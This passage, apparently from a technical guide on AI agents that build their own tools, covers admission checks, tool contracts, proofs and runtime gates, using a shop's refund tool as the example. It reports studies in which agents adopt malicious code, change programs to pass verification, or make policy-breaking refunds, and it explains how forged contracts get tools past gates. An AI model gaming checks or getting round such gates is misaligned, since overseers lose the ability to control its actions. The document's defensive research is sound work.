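These steps catch different faults. A scan can find a weakness in code that no test reaches, while a test can find a mistake that matches no known pattern, and would reveal the repeated payment as soon as the stand-in service failed to answer. The comparison with the manifest matters because declarations are often wrong, as Pandey and colleagues found with marketplace skills.

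### When an approval expires

An approval holds only under the conditions in which the tool passed its checks. Changed code is the easiest case to handle. Before each call, the harness recomputes the hash of the tool's code, and if it differs from the approved hash, the tool must go through all the checks again. This should happen even after a one-line edit, since that edit could delete the line that rejects amounts above $200.

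A changed dependency is harder to notice, because the tool's own file stays the same. The archive tool relies on a standard Python function to unpack files. If a new release of that function refused paths that lead out of the folder, the tool would become safe without any edit, and going back to the old release would make it unsafe again. The hash therefore has to cover the packages as well. An outside service can change without altering any file on the shop's computers, so the shop can only repeat its tests of the service at intervals and compare the results.

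An agent can reuse a tool in a new context without changing its code, as it did when it applied the tool for removing personal data to medical records. To catch this, the approval has to state the conditions under which the tool is valid, for example that it works on customer tables with columns for names and telephone numbers. A call on any other table then triggers a new check. The harness can detect a new table fairly easily, but it has much more difficulty detecting a new purpose for the same table.

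Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool and checking it again at every reuse. The proposal is untested, and the checks would take up some of the time that a stored tool saves. It seems sensible to repeat the check only for calls where the data, the purpose or the recipient has changed.

### Relying on the agent's own judgement

The scanner that takes the fewest resources is the agent itself, which can read code and decline to use it. Shao and colleagues tested how well this works when agents adopt code from the internet. They made 371 malicious samples by inserting harmful code from an existing benchmark into eight popular, general-purpose projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A program turned each project into one long text, and the agent had to decide whether to package the project as a tool.

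The six models let almost all of the 371 samples through. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one (0.27%), and the best model, Qwen3-235B, refused 27 (7.28%).

The researchers then told two of the models to assess the project's safety and to refuse if they found it unsafe. Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. Such a large change from a short instruction suggests that the models could already recognize much of the harmful code but didn't look for it while doing the packaging task. An operator should include such an instruction, but it isn't an adequate check by itself, because more than 110 malicious samples still got past each model.

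All 371 samples were malicious, so the refusal rates don't measure how often the warned models would have refused harmless projects. A model that refused everything would score 100%. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well be better at spotting hidden code. But a milder form of the same weakness could remain whenever the agent trying to get a tool to work also decides whether the tool is safe.

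### Collecting evidence about a tool

A separate checker can gather evidence the agent never had. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes one close to the procedure above. The checker starts with the tool's description, then records the requests the tool makes to the operating system. Next, it runs the tool with stand-ins for outside services and notes what data the tool reads, sends and changes. Finally, it analyses the source code, if available. It turns the results into simple facts, such as "this tool contacts the network" or "this tool reads passwords", and compares the tool's declared purpose with its observed effects.

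A set of logical rules then determines whether to admit the tool, admit it with a warning, restrict it or reject it. One rule might reject any tool that both runs shell commands and contacts the network. The same facts always produce the same decision, and a person can look up which rule caused it.

Ravindran and Deochake tried this on 16 tools, eight harmless and eight malicious. The malicious ones were altered versions of real tools that still did their advertised job and kept their original descriptions. Each row of the table adds one type of evidence to those used in the rows above.

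| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 50% |
| Operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 81% |
| Effects in a trial run | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 88% |
| Source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 81% |

Descriptions alone were useless, since a malicious tool can keep the description of a harmless one. Running the tool helped most. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two harmless ones. One of these was a program for controlling a terminal, which is meant to start other programs, run code and capture the screen, even though those abilities are dangerous.

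The best score, 88%, is less impressive than it looks because restricted tools count as admitted. At that level of evidence, the rules restricted all eight harmless tools and the two malicious ones they failed to reject. Whether this is good enough depends on what the restrictions prevent, but Ravindran and Deochake tested admission separately from the later checks on individual calls.

They also replaced the logical rules with a scoring program and with a language model given the same facts. All three methods reached 88% with evidence from trial runs. Once they added the source code, the scoring program rejected every malicious tool but also five of the eight harmless ones.

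Sixteen tools are too few to estimate error rates. Fourteen correct decisions out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 97%, and the difference between 88% and 81% is a single tool. Half the tools in the test were also malicious, a much higher share than in a normal library. In a library of 1,000 tools with ten malicious ones, a check with error rates like those in the last row would reject about nine of the malicious tools and nearly 250 harmless ones. The test is still reasonable evidence that running a tool is more informative than reading its description.

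An admission check that examines tools one at a time can also miss harmful combinations, however good the evidence about each tool. In one of Ravindran and Deochake's examples, one tool reads records from a database and another updates a project on GitHub. Both should be admitted, but using the first and then the second can publish the records. ToolGuardian therefore applies further rules at each call. In a test of 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several, all three methods made the right decision every time. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. When they removed the rules about combinations from the scoring program, it allowed four harmful sequences.

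### A contract for the refund tool

The shop can't test whether the refund tool works correctly until it has written down what "correctly" means. Let T be the total that the shop has already committed to refunds today. For a refund of amount a for item i on order o, a contract might read:

| When | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Before the call | Item i is on order o, and the shop has not refunded it |
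| Before the call | 0 < a ≤ $200, and a is no more than the item's price |
| Before the call | T + a ≤ $10,000 |
| After the call | The tool has sent at most one payment instruction, for amount a, to the account that paid for order o |
| After the call | If it sent one, T has risen by a and item i counts as refunded |
| After the call | If it sent none, T is unchanged and the request is in an employee's queue |

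The caller is responsible for meeting the conditions before the call. If T is already $9,900 and the agent asks for $200, the contract does not cover the result, so a gate has to check these conditions at each call. Whenever they hold, the tool must meet the conditions after the call. The tool that pays again after a missing answer fails to meet them because it sends two instructions.

Suppose the tool sends one correct payment and then copies the customer's home address from the order to a stranger's server. The payment and the total are both right, so the tool satisfies every line of the contract and would pass any test based on it. The contract does not rule out the leak because it covers payments, totals and the queue, but not other messages.

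The shop could add a line requiring the tool to send nothing except the payment instruction. Every contract would benefit from a condition that anything it doesn't mention must stay unchanged, because nobody can list all possible harms.

The contract also permits a tool that puts every request in the queue and never pays anyone. That tool would be safe but useless, so the shop needs to measure usefulness separately.

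### Proof for every input

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to try. A proof can cover all of them. If Φ(x) means that input x meets the conditions before the call, and Ψ(x, y) means that result y meets the conditions after it, the aim is to prove that tool f satisfies

for every x, Φ(x) implies Ψ(x, f(x)).

Programmers have long been able to prove this for some ordinary code. It is harder for a tool that calls a language model, for example to work out from a customer's complaint which item arrived broken, because nobody can predict the model's answer for every complaint.

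Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, get around this by proving facts about the code that surrounds the model. Each call to the model gets its own contract. In the shop, this might require that the model's answer names an item on the order and an amount no higher than its price. The call then works like this:

1. The program asks the model for an answer and checks it against the contract.
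2. If the answer passes, the program uses it. If not, the program asks again and includes the conditions that failed.
3. After five failures, the program gives up on the model and runs a fallback, a piece of ordinary code that always satisfies the contract. The shop's fallback would put the complaint in the queue, and its contract would have to allow that result.

The result of the call satisfies the contract whatever the model produces, because it has either passed the check or come from the fallback. The proof therefore needs no assumptions about the model and still holds if someone retrains it.

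A language model writes the whole program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier tries to prove that the fallback meets its contract, then that the complete program meets the user's specification. When a proof fails, the verifier returns the part of the program responsible and the model tries again. If no attempt succeeds, there is no program to use, which happened in two of 35 tasks that involved finding a mathematical formula.

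One test used HumanEvalDafny, a set of programs to which the agent must add the annotations a verifier needs to prove them correct. An agent can cheat by changing the program into one that is easier to prove, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own changed or damaged the program in 8.1% of cases. SEVerA's specification forbids such changes, and its fallback returns the original program. SEVerA solved 97.0% of the tasks, compared with 86.9% for the best existing agent, and never broke the specification. A version without the specification solved 84.8% and broke it in 5.1% of cases.

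The airline part of τ²-bench is closer to the shop. It simulates customers who want to change or cancel bookings, under company rules about what each customer is allowed. All the agents ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interactions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Agent-C, written by hand with the same rule checker | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA without the rules | 44.7% | 25.5% |
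| SEVerA | 52.6% | 0% |

The zero in the last row follows from the design, because a checker examines every call before it takes effect. More surprisingly, the agent completed more tasks with the rules than without them. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the specification removes bad shortcuts early, which steers the search towards better programs. The airline result is weak evidence for this, since the two versions differ by three tasks out of 38, but the gap on HumanEvalDafny is more convincing.

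A system can also obey the rules yet often fail to serve the customer. Almost half the airline tasks failed, and the fallback produced the final output in 21.6% of cases.

The proof covers only what the specification states. If the shop proved its refund tool against the contract above without the line about other messages, the proof would succeed for the tool that leaks addresses. The proof also relies on several things that nobody has proved:

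- The checkers that the user supplies must be right. If the function that looks up an item's price returns the wrong price, the tool can pay too much and still count as verified.
- The assumed facts about other functions must be true.
- The translation must be faithful, because the verifier works on the Dafny version but the computer runs a translation into Python.

The specification also does not limit how many times a program may call the model or how much it may spend. Banerjee and colleagues leave these limits to future work.

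Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government research funding agency ARIA, aimed for proof of this sort. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". ARIA announced a change of course in November 2025, in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. General-purpose models were improving so fast that ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for the purpose and widened its work on tools for proof instead. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and turns to making society more resilient, starting with secure software. Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce,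 trust will depend more on their specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit those most carefully.

### When the contract is false

Someone may also falsify a contract. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, examine what happens when a gate they had designed earlier relies on a falsified contract. Each tool's contract lists what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. The gate uses the contracts to find the most efficient series of tools that leads to the user's goal, and offers the agent only the next tool in it. If the goal is to summarize an e-mail, the tool for sending e-mail isn't in that series, so even an agent that obeys an attacker's instructions can't call it.

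An attacker can defeat this without persuading the agent of anything. Suppose the e-mail tool's contract falsely states that the tool needs no preparation and produces a summary. The tool then appears to be the easiest way to reach the goal, so the gate offers it. In a simulation with an agent that follows every malicious instruction, such forgeries worked in all 24 trials, across eight dangerous tools.

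Marking a dangerous tool as low-risk failed by itself in all 24 trials, but succeeded 25% of the time in a separate test that changed one field at a time. Iyer and Babu explain that a false risk label can work only if the tool is already on the path to the goal, which may account for the difference. The fields that describe what a tool needs and does still need the most protection.

Their defence, ContractGuard, adds three checks. It accepts a contract only if it has a trusted signature. Otherwise, it uses a trusted reference copy or removes the tool. It compares the important fields with the reference copy and restores any that differ. When the tool runs, it discards any result that the contract doesn't declare, so that a tool can't grant itself an authorization.

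Iyer and Babu then used a program to try all 256 combinations of forgeries in their model against each dangerous tool. No combination got past all three checks, but every smaller set of checks let at least one through. The search also found a flaw in an early version that let an attacker delete the authorization requirement and keep a valid signature. Six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, behaved as the simulation predicted. When given the forged shortcut, every model called the dangerous tool in all its trials without the checks and never called it with them.

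The search is exhaustive only within a simplified model, where a tool is a list of declared facts with no code behind it. ContractGuard also depends on the reference copy, because if an attacker can replace that copy, ContractGuard will restore the false values.

An agent-made tool starts with no reference copy, so the admission check has to create one. Once the refund tool has passed, a component outside the agent's reach should sign the tool's contract together with the hash of its code. If the agent held the signing key, it could approve any tool.

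ContractGuard checks a tool's results after the tool has run, so it can keep an undeclared effect out of the gate's records but can't undo the effect. For example, it can't recall an e-mail the tool has sent. Iyer and Babu recommend pairing it with controls such as a trial run, a sandbox or a person's approval, which act before an irreversible step.

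## Checking each action while the tool runs

An admission check approves a tool's code, but the same code can make both allowed and forbidden payments. Whether the refund tool may pay another $200 depends on how much the shop has already refunded that day, which nobody could know when they approved the tool. A gate therefore has to allow or block each payment after the tool requests it and before the money is sent.

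### One payment through the gate

For each refund, the gate in front of the payment service does the following:

1. It intercepts the request. The tool has no password for the payment service, so it can't pay any other way.
2. It reads trusted data. It takes the price and the paying account from the order records, the date from a clock the agent can't change, and the day's total from its own record. It doesn't use the agent's figures for any of these.
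3. It evaluates the rules. If it can't read the data a rule needs, for instance because the order records are offline, it treats the rule as broken.
4. It chooses an outcome. It can allow the payment, block it, ask a person, or replace it with another action, such as adding the request to an employee's queue.
5. It records the result. If it allows the payment, it adds the amount to the day's total before passing on the request. It also logs each blocked request and the rule that blocked it.

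Let T be the total already reserved and a the amount requested. The rule for the daily maximum is T + a ≤ $10,000. Suppose T is $9,700 when four requests arrive one after another:

| Request | Total if allowed | Decision | Reserved total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | $9,880 | Allow | $9,880 |
| $200 | $10,080 | Block | $9,880 |
| $90 | $9,970 | Allow | $9,970 |
| $30 | $10,000 | Allow | $10,000 |

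A blocked request leaves T unchanged, so the $90 and $30 refunds still fit after the gate blocks the $200 request. If the $200 request had come first, the gate would have allowed it and the $90 request, blocked the $180 and $30 requests, and finished at $9,990. The rule keeps the shop within its maximum, but it doesn't give priority to the customers who most deserve their money that day.

The check and the update have to be one indivisible step. Suppose two requests for $180 arrive together when T is $9,700. If the gate reads the total for both before it updates either, each request appears to bring the total to $9,880, and both pass. The shop pays $360 and ends the day at $10,060. If both requests also write $9,880 as the new total, the record omits one payment and the gate will allow still more.

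A lock or a database transaction prevents this by making the second request wait until the gate has finished with the first. The gate then checks the second request against a total of $9,880 and rejects it. The lock has to cover only the comparison and the addition. Once the gate has reserved the money, it can release the lock and wait as long as necessary for the payment service.

Waiting for a person's approval creates a longer delay of the same kind. An employee may approve a refund an hour after the gate checked it, and by then other customers' refunds may have used up the day's allowance. The gate should either reserve the amount while the request waits or check the rules again after the approval.

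A cumulative limit also catches payments that an agent has split up. If the only rule is a maximum of $200 per call, an agent can refund $600 by making three $200 calls. If T is $9,700 before the first call, the daily limit stops the second, which would bring the total to $10,100. Early in the day, though, all three would fit. To stop them then, the gate needs another running total, such as the amount refunded on each order, which must not exceed what the customer paid. Each total must also cover every way of producing the same effect. If the gate kept a separate daily total for each tool, the agent could get a new $10,000 allowance by writing a second refund tool.

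### Rules about one action and rules about history

Many limits can be checked one action at a time, without a running total. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such limits as rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son, but the agent might pick another Bob. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider its plan.

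They tested the rules on a simulated household robot. One rule let the robot pour water only onto items on an approved list, such as houseplants, so it couldn't pour water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in any one of ten categories. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

These results show that simple rules can block dangers the rule-writer knows about. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test collection, so the zeros don't measure how many dangers a rule-writer would miss. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules from examples instead, they caught about 71% of the hazards.

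The rules also raise false alarms. In tests on a coding agent, they flagged 333 programs, but the researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. These rules examine the text of a program, and Wang and colleagues note that tracing how data move through the program would be more accurate. Checking the text is even less reliable for an agent-made tool, because the tool can delete a file in many ways that a rule looking for one delete command would miss. A rule attached to the deletion itself would cover all of them.

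Some normally permitted actions can become violations because of what happened before them or because of facts that don't appear in the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C for these cases. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. An agent guarded by a second language model looked up the order and disclosed its details, although the shop's policy required it to identify the customer first.

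Agent-C's rule for this case lets the agent look up an order only if it has already called the tool that identifies a customer, that call succeeded, and the customer it found owns the order. Without the last condition, a customer could prove their own identity and then have the agent look up a stranger's order.

To apply such rules, Agent-C keeps a list of every call with its arguments, its result and the relevant facts at the time. It adds the proposed call to the list, translates the list and the rules into logic, and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If they can't, the call doesn't run.

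Another test used a rule similar to the shop's own rule on where refunds may go. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain, and Claude tried to send the money there. Agent-C compared the proposed destination with the order record and blocked the refund.

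The formal version of this rule also shows how easily a translation can drop a requirement. It accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", whereas the policy requires a gift card that already exists in the customer's account. Unless another rule checks who owns the card, a refund could go to someone else's.

On the retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Conformance is 100% by design because a call that breaks a rule never runs, but its value depends on the quality of the rules. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

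Agent-C can also express a duty, such as closing every file the agent opens. As with the calendar agent's duty to send notices, the gate can't force the agent to comply. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C detects this but can only end the session with an error.

### Checking results and predicting trouble

Agent-C's refund rule protects the payment service from a bad request. A tool can also return a wrong result, which the agent then uses to choose its next action. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a contract for each tool, which the system checks before and after every call. The system keeps a store of facts that it treats as trusted, and a tool may run only if those facts meet the tool's conditions. After the call, the system adds the result to the store only if it has the right form and satisfies the contract. Otherwise it discards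 the result.

The conditions also affect which tool the agent chooses. ToolGate ranks the candidate tools by how well they suit the current step, removes those whose conditions don't hold, and rescales the rest:

p*(t) = p(t)·c(t) / Σ p(t′)·c(t′)

Here p(t) is the ranking score of tool t, c(t) is 1 if its conditions hold and 0 if they don't, and the sum covers all candidates. Suppose the refund tool scores 0.5, the order lookup 0.3 and the e-mail tool 0.2. If the agent hasn't looked up the order yet, the refund tool's score falls to 0 and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The agent is then more likely to look up the order.

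Liu and colleagues report that ToolGate outperformed five other methods on most measures. With GPT-5.2, it solved 45% of the tasks in managing code repositories, compared with 39% for the best alternative. If that set has 33 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the gap is two tasks. More importantly, the main experiment measures completed tasks and solution quality, so it doesn't show how much harm the contracts prevent.

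Checking a tool's results can keep false information out of later decisions, but it can't bring back what the tool has already sent. With a payment, discarding a bad result can even cause harm. Suppose the payment service refunds $200 but returns a garbled confirmation. ToolGate would reject the confirmation, so its store would still show the item as not refunded. The conditions for a refund would still hold, and the agent could pay again. The shop's gate avoids this by reserving the money before the call and keeping it reserved until the outcome is known.

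Other dangers build up gradually, with no single action that a rule would clearly forbid. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a household agent that turns on the stove to cook dinner and then gets a request to fetch a package from the porch. The safety rule forbids leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Nothing is wrong when the agent walks out, but a check that reacts only after ten minutes is too late. ProbGuard tries to give a warning earlier, in four steps:

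1. A person chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The system records 30 runs of a task and counts how often each state follows each other state. In one model, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps from the state in which it was in the kitchen with the stove off, or about 17%.
3. From these frequencies, it computes the probability that a run now in a given state will never reach an unsafe one.
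4. While the agent works, the system looks up this probability and intervenes if it falls below a chosen threshold.

With so few runs, some possible steps will never appear in the data. ProbGuard can add one to the count of every physically possible step, so that unseen steps don't get a probability of zero.

The intervention can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. If the probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, for instance, the warning names the rule and the risky step, and the agent plans again. In household tasks with GPT-4o mini, the choice made a large difference:

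| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

ProbGuard's strictest stopping rule prevented most unsafe runs but left nearly nine out of ten tasks unfinished. When ProbGuard issued warnings instead, the agent finished far more tasks. However, the agent may ignore a warning, so this version can't enforce a hard limit.

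The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, where it warned of a violation up to 38.7 seconds ahead. At the threshold that gave this result, it also raised a false alarm on every safe drive in a separate test. At a threshold with no false alarms, the longest warning was 15.8 seconds and the shortest was a hundredth of a second, too short to be useful.

The probabilities are uncertain. ProbGuard calculates that a formal guarantee would take at least 185 recorded runs for driving and 530 for household tasks, and sometimes far more, and it acknowledges that 30 runs is below those numbers. The system also learns from past runs and doesn't update its model during use, so if an agent writes a new tool that changes how the agent works, the old frequencies may no longer describe its behavior. Prediction doesn't help with the refund total, because addition gives the exact effect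 of the next payment.

### When a model has to judge meaning

A fixed rule is enough when the gate can read every fact that the rule needs and the answer doesn't depend on interpretation. The shop's decisions divide roughly like this:

| Question | How to decide |
|---|---|
| Would this refund take the day's total above $10,000? | Fixed rule on the gate's total |
| Is the money going back to the account that paid? | Fixed rule on the order record |
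| Did the customer prove their identity before the agent opened the order? | Fixed rule on earlier calls |
| Does the photograph show the damaged vase from this order? | A model or an employee |
| Does this e-mail reveal something private about another customer? | A model or an employee, unless the e-mail follows a fixed template |

Designers can sometimes replace a judgment about meaning with a fixed rule about where a value came from. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a rule for an airline agent requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same booking. The system tracks which results contributed to each value, so it can reject an amount that the language model invented. But an amount calculated as ten times the ticket price would also derive from the lookup, so the gate also needs a maximum.

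When only a model can judge a request, it should be able to add restrictions but never remove them. The gate can first block any refund that breaks the fixed rules, then pass the remaining requests to a model, which can send a doubtful photograph to an employee. If a customer fools the model with a picture of someone else's vase, the shop may lose $200, but the daily maximum still applies.

The agent should preferably not judge its own actions. AgentSpec's option to have the agent's model reconsider its plan can catch a careless mistake, but an agent that has believed a customer's false story may well approve its own plan because it still believes the story.

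### A trusted way out

Blocking an action prevents one harm but leaves the agent with an unfinished job. The agent may try again, look for another route or give up. When Agent-C blocks a call, it requests a different one from the language model. If it has access to the model's word probabilities, it can go back to the part of the call that failed. With commercial models that don't provide this access, it has to request the whole call again. After a set number of failures, it sends the agent an error message that lists possible causes. This can help, because an agent that learns the daily limit is used up has less reason to keep sending the same refund.

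All this still relies on the agent to find an acceptable action. The Simplex architecture doesn't, because it keeps a trusted baseline controller ready to take over from the unproven advanced one. In the standard form, engineers have to prove that the baseline controller and the decision module that switches between the two controllers are both correct.

As with the car near the wall, it isn't enough for the next state to be safe. The decision module has to ask whether the baseline controller could still recover from it. Let x be the current state, u the proposed command, w any disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and f(x, u, w) the resulting state. If R is the recovery region, the module allows u only if

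f(x, u, w) is in R for every possible w.

Otherwise it hands control to the baseline controller. It can return control later, once the advanced controller proposes acceptable commands again.

The difficulty is to prove that the baseline controller always works. For machines with complicated motion, there is no general method for building a controller with such a proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for it. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, such as aircraft and robots under software control.) In their version, the backup controller may contain mistakes, because the decision module checks each of its plans before relying on it. Every step works as follows:

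1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with this command and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays safe throughout and could safely repeat the last command forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
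5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

The machine starts with a safe plan stored. At each step, it either replaces that plan with a new one that has passed the check or continues with the rest of the old one, which is still safe. So it always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers do. This proof of safety assumes that the decision module is correct and that its simulation covers everything the real machine might do.

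Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 fighters. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, and the advanced controller flies each one straight towards the opposite side, so they would all meet in the middle. The backup controller uses neural networks from a system for avoiding collisions between two aircraft, and the researchers applied it to larger groups.

With three aircraft, the collision-avoidance system on its own let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. Black-Box Simplex also interfered less. In a test with four aircraft, both systems avoided a collision, but the original system kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let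 them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their routes.

The check could be too slow outside the simulator. The simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. If the laptop had to simulate 15 aircraft in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. A real system would probably need to run the simulations in parallel. If a check were slow, the aircraft would continue with the stored plan, so it would remain safe but make less progress.

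The fallback has to end in a state that the machine or software can remain in. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the first stored plan has every aircraft fly in a separate circle forever. A car could pull over, and a drone could land.

### Stopping, undoing and returning to a plan

For a single refund, the simplest fallback is a safe stop. The gate blocks the payment, leaves the order unchanged and puts the request in an employee's queue. The customer has to wait, but nothing gets worse in the meantime.

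If a tool has already changed something, undoing the change may be better than stopping. A database can treat several changes as one transaction and cancel all of them if one fails. The folder-copying tool could restore the live folder from a backup if the gate blocks a later step. Undoing a change works only if nobody outside has acted on it. For example, restoring the live system's settings won't take back wrong prices it has already sent to customers.

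When a tool can't restore the old state, it may be able to take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of the old one. An agent that cancelled the wrong flight can book the same flight again, although the seat may be gone or cost more. A shop that paid a refund twice can ask the customer to return the money. The gate should lower the day's total only once the money has arrived, since the customer may refuse.

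A compensating action can do damage too, so it has to pass the gate like any other action. It may also fail, so the agent needs another fallback, usually a person.

An agent in the middle of a longer task may need guidance on what to do next more than it needs an undo. Soteria, the system that He, Desai and colleagues describe, prepares this guidance before the task begins. The agent writes a plan as a set of stages, with the tool calls that lead from one to the next and a condition for each branch. A program then translates the plan into Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier that SEVerA also uses, and tries to prove that:

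- every call meets the conditions in its tool's contract;
- the plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end;
- every path through the plan obeys the company's policy.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight booking. The airline forbids this if the customer has already taken one of the flights, and allows it within 24 hours of booking. The agent plans to look up the booking, check its age and cancel it if it is recent enough. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether the customer has flown. The agent then repairs the plan, with up to eight retries, before it calls any tool.

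A gate also checks each call while the agent works, because the agent may depart from its plan and some plans never get a full proof. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the gate blocks the call, and the agent can look at the plan's remaining steps to see that it must check the flights first. The agent may still do harmless things outside the plan, such as looking up another booking when the customer asks, unless a stricter mode is on.

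He and colleagues ran Soteria on 207 tasks with each of four language models and found no violations of the rules. On airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 56% for the best of four alternatives. They wrote the rules with the help of a language model and corrected some of them while auditing the results, so the finding of no violations applies to their own final version of the rules.

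Their conclusion that safety and usefulness need not be traded off is too strong. Their measure of success counts only tasks completed without a violation, which favours a system that never has one. If tasks completed with violations are also counted, the unguarded Opus model finished 30.2% of the tasks with files, documents and terminals, while Soteria finished 18.6%. Planning also costs money. Running Opus on an airline task cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard.

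It is also hard to tell how much the plan helps after a refusal. The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time for airline tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, there were 13 violations with an unchecked plan, 12 after they added verification and reusable partial plans, and none after they added the gate. Adding the gate also raised success from 50% to 60%. So the gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement in compliance. The researchers did not test the same gate without a plan, which would have shown whether the agent recovers better when it has a plan to return to.

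### When stopping halfway does harm

Stopping the agent is safe only if the present state is acceptable, and in the kitchen example it isn't. If the monitor halts the agent on the porch, the stove will stay on. For this case, the ProbGuard paper suggests sending the agent back to the kitchen, switching off the stove remotely or asking a person for help. The gate must still allow these remedies when it blocks every other action in an emergency.

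The shop can get into a similar position with money. Suppose the agent writes an exchange tool for a customer who wants to exchange a $200 vase for a $180 one. The tool first charges $180 for the new vase and then refunds $200 for the old one. If the day's total is $9,880, the charge goes through, but the refund would bring the total to $10,080, so the gate blocks it and the customer has paid for both vases.

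If the gate counts reversing the charge as a refund, it will block the reversal too, because the total would reach $10,060. The tool then can't finish the exchange or undo the charge, even though the gate applied its rule correctly each time.

The gate can prevent this by treating the exchange as a whole and reserving $200 for the refund before it allows the charge. If the total is already $9,880, there isn't enough room to reserve the refund, so the gate refuses the exchange before the customer is charged. If the total is $9,700, the gate reserves the $200 so that no other refund can use it. That reservation would also cover reversing the $180 charge if the shop had no more vases.

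This applies the idea behind Black-Box Simplex to software. The gate allows a step only if it already has a way out of the resulting state, including the money and permissions required. The gate can check this for charges and refunds because it can calculate their effects, but not for a tool whose effects nobody can predict. An e-mail can't be undone once the customer has read it, so the exchange tool should send its confirmation last, after both payments have gone through.

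## Testing whether the limits hold

The shop now has a gate, a sandbox, a log and a fallback, and any of them could fail in a way nobody planned for. Tests have to show whether harmful payments still get through and whether customers who are owed money still receive it.

### What to measure

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds during a test, and 20 of them break a rule. If the gate lets one of the 20 through, its miss rate is 5%. If it also blocks 49 of the 980 permitted refunds, its false-block rate is 5% too. The gate has then blocked 68 refunds, and 49 of them, or 72%, were permitted. Its accuracy is still 95%, so accuracy alone would not show that most of the blocks were mistakes.

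These rates can also be reported separately in a way that flatters the gate. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, avoid this by testing in pairs. Each pair combines a prohibited use of some data with a permitted use that the task requires, and the system scores

C = (1 − D)A

where D is 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead and A is 1 if the permitted one is completed. Only a system that gets both right scores 1. One checker in their experiments looked for sensitive kinds of content. It withheld most of the prohibited data, yet it didn't pass a single pair, because it failed to let the permitted data through.

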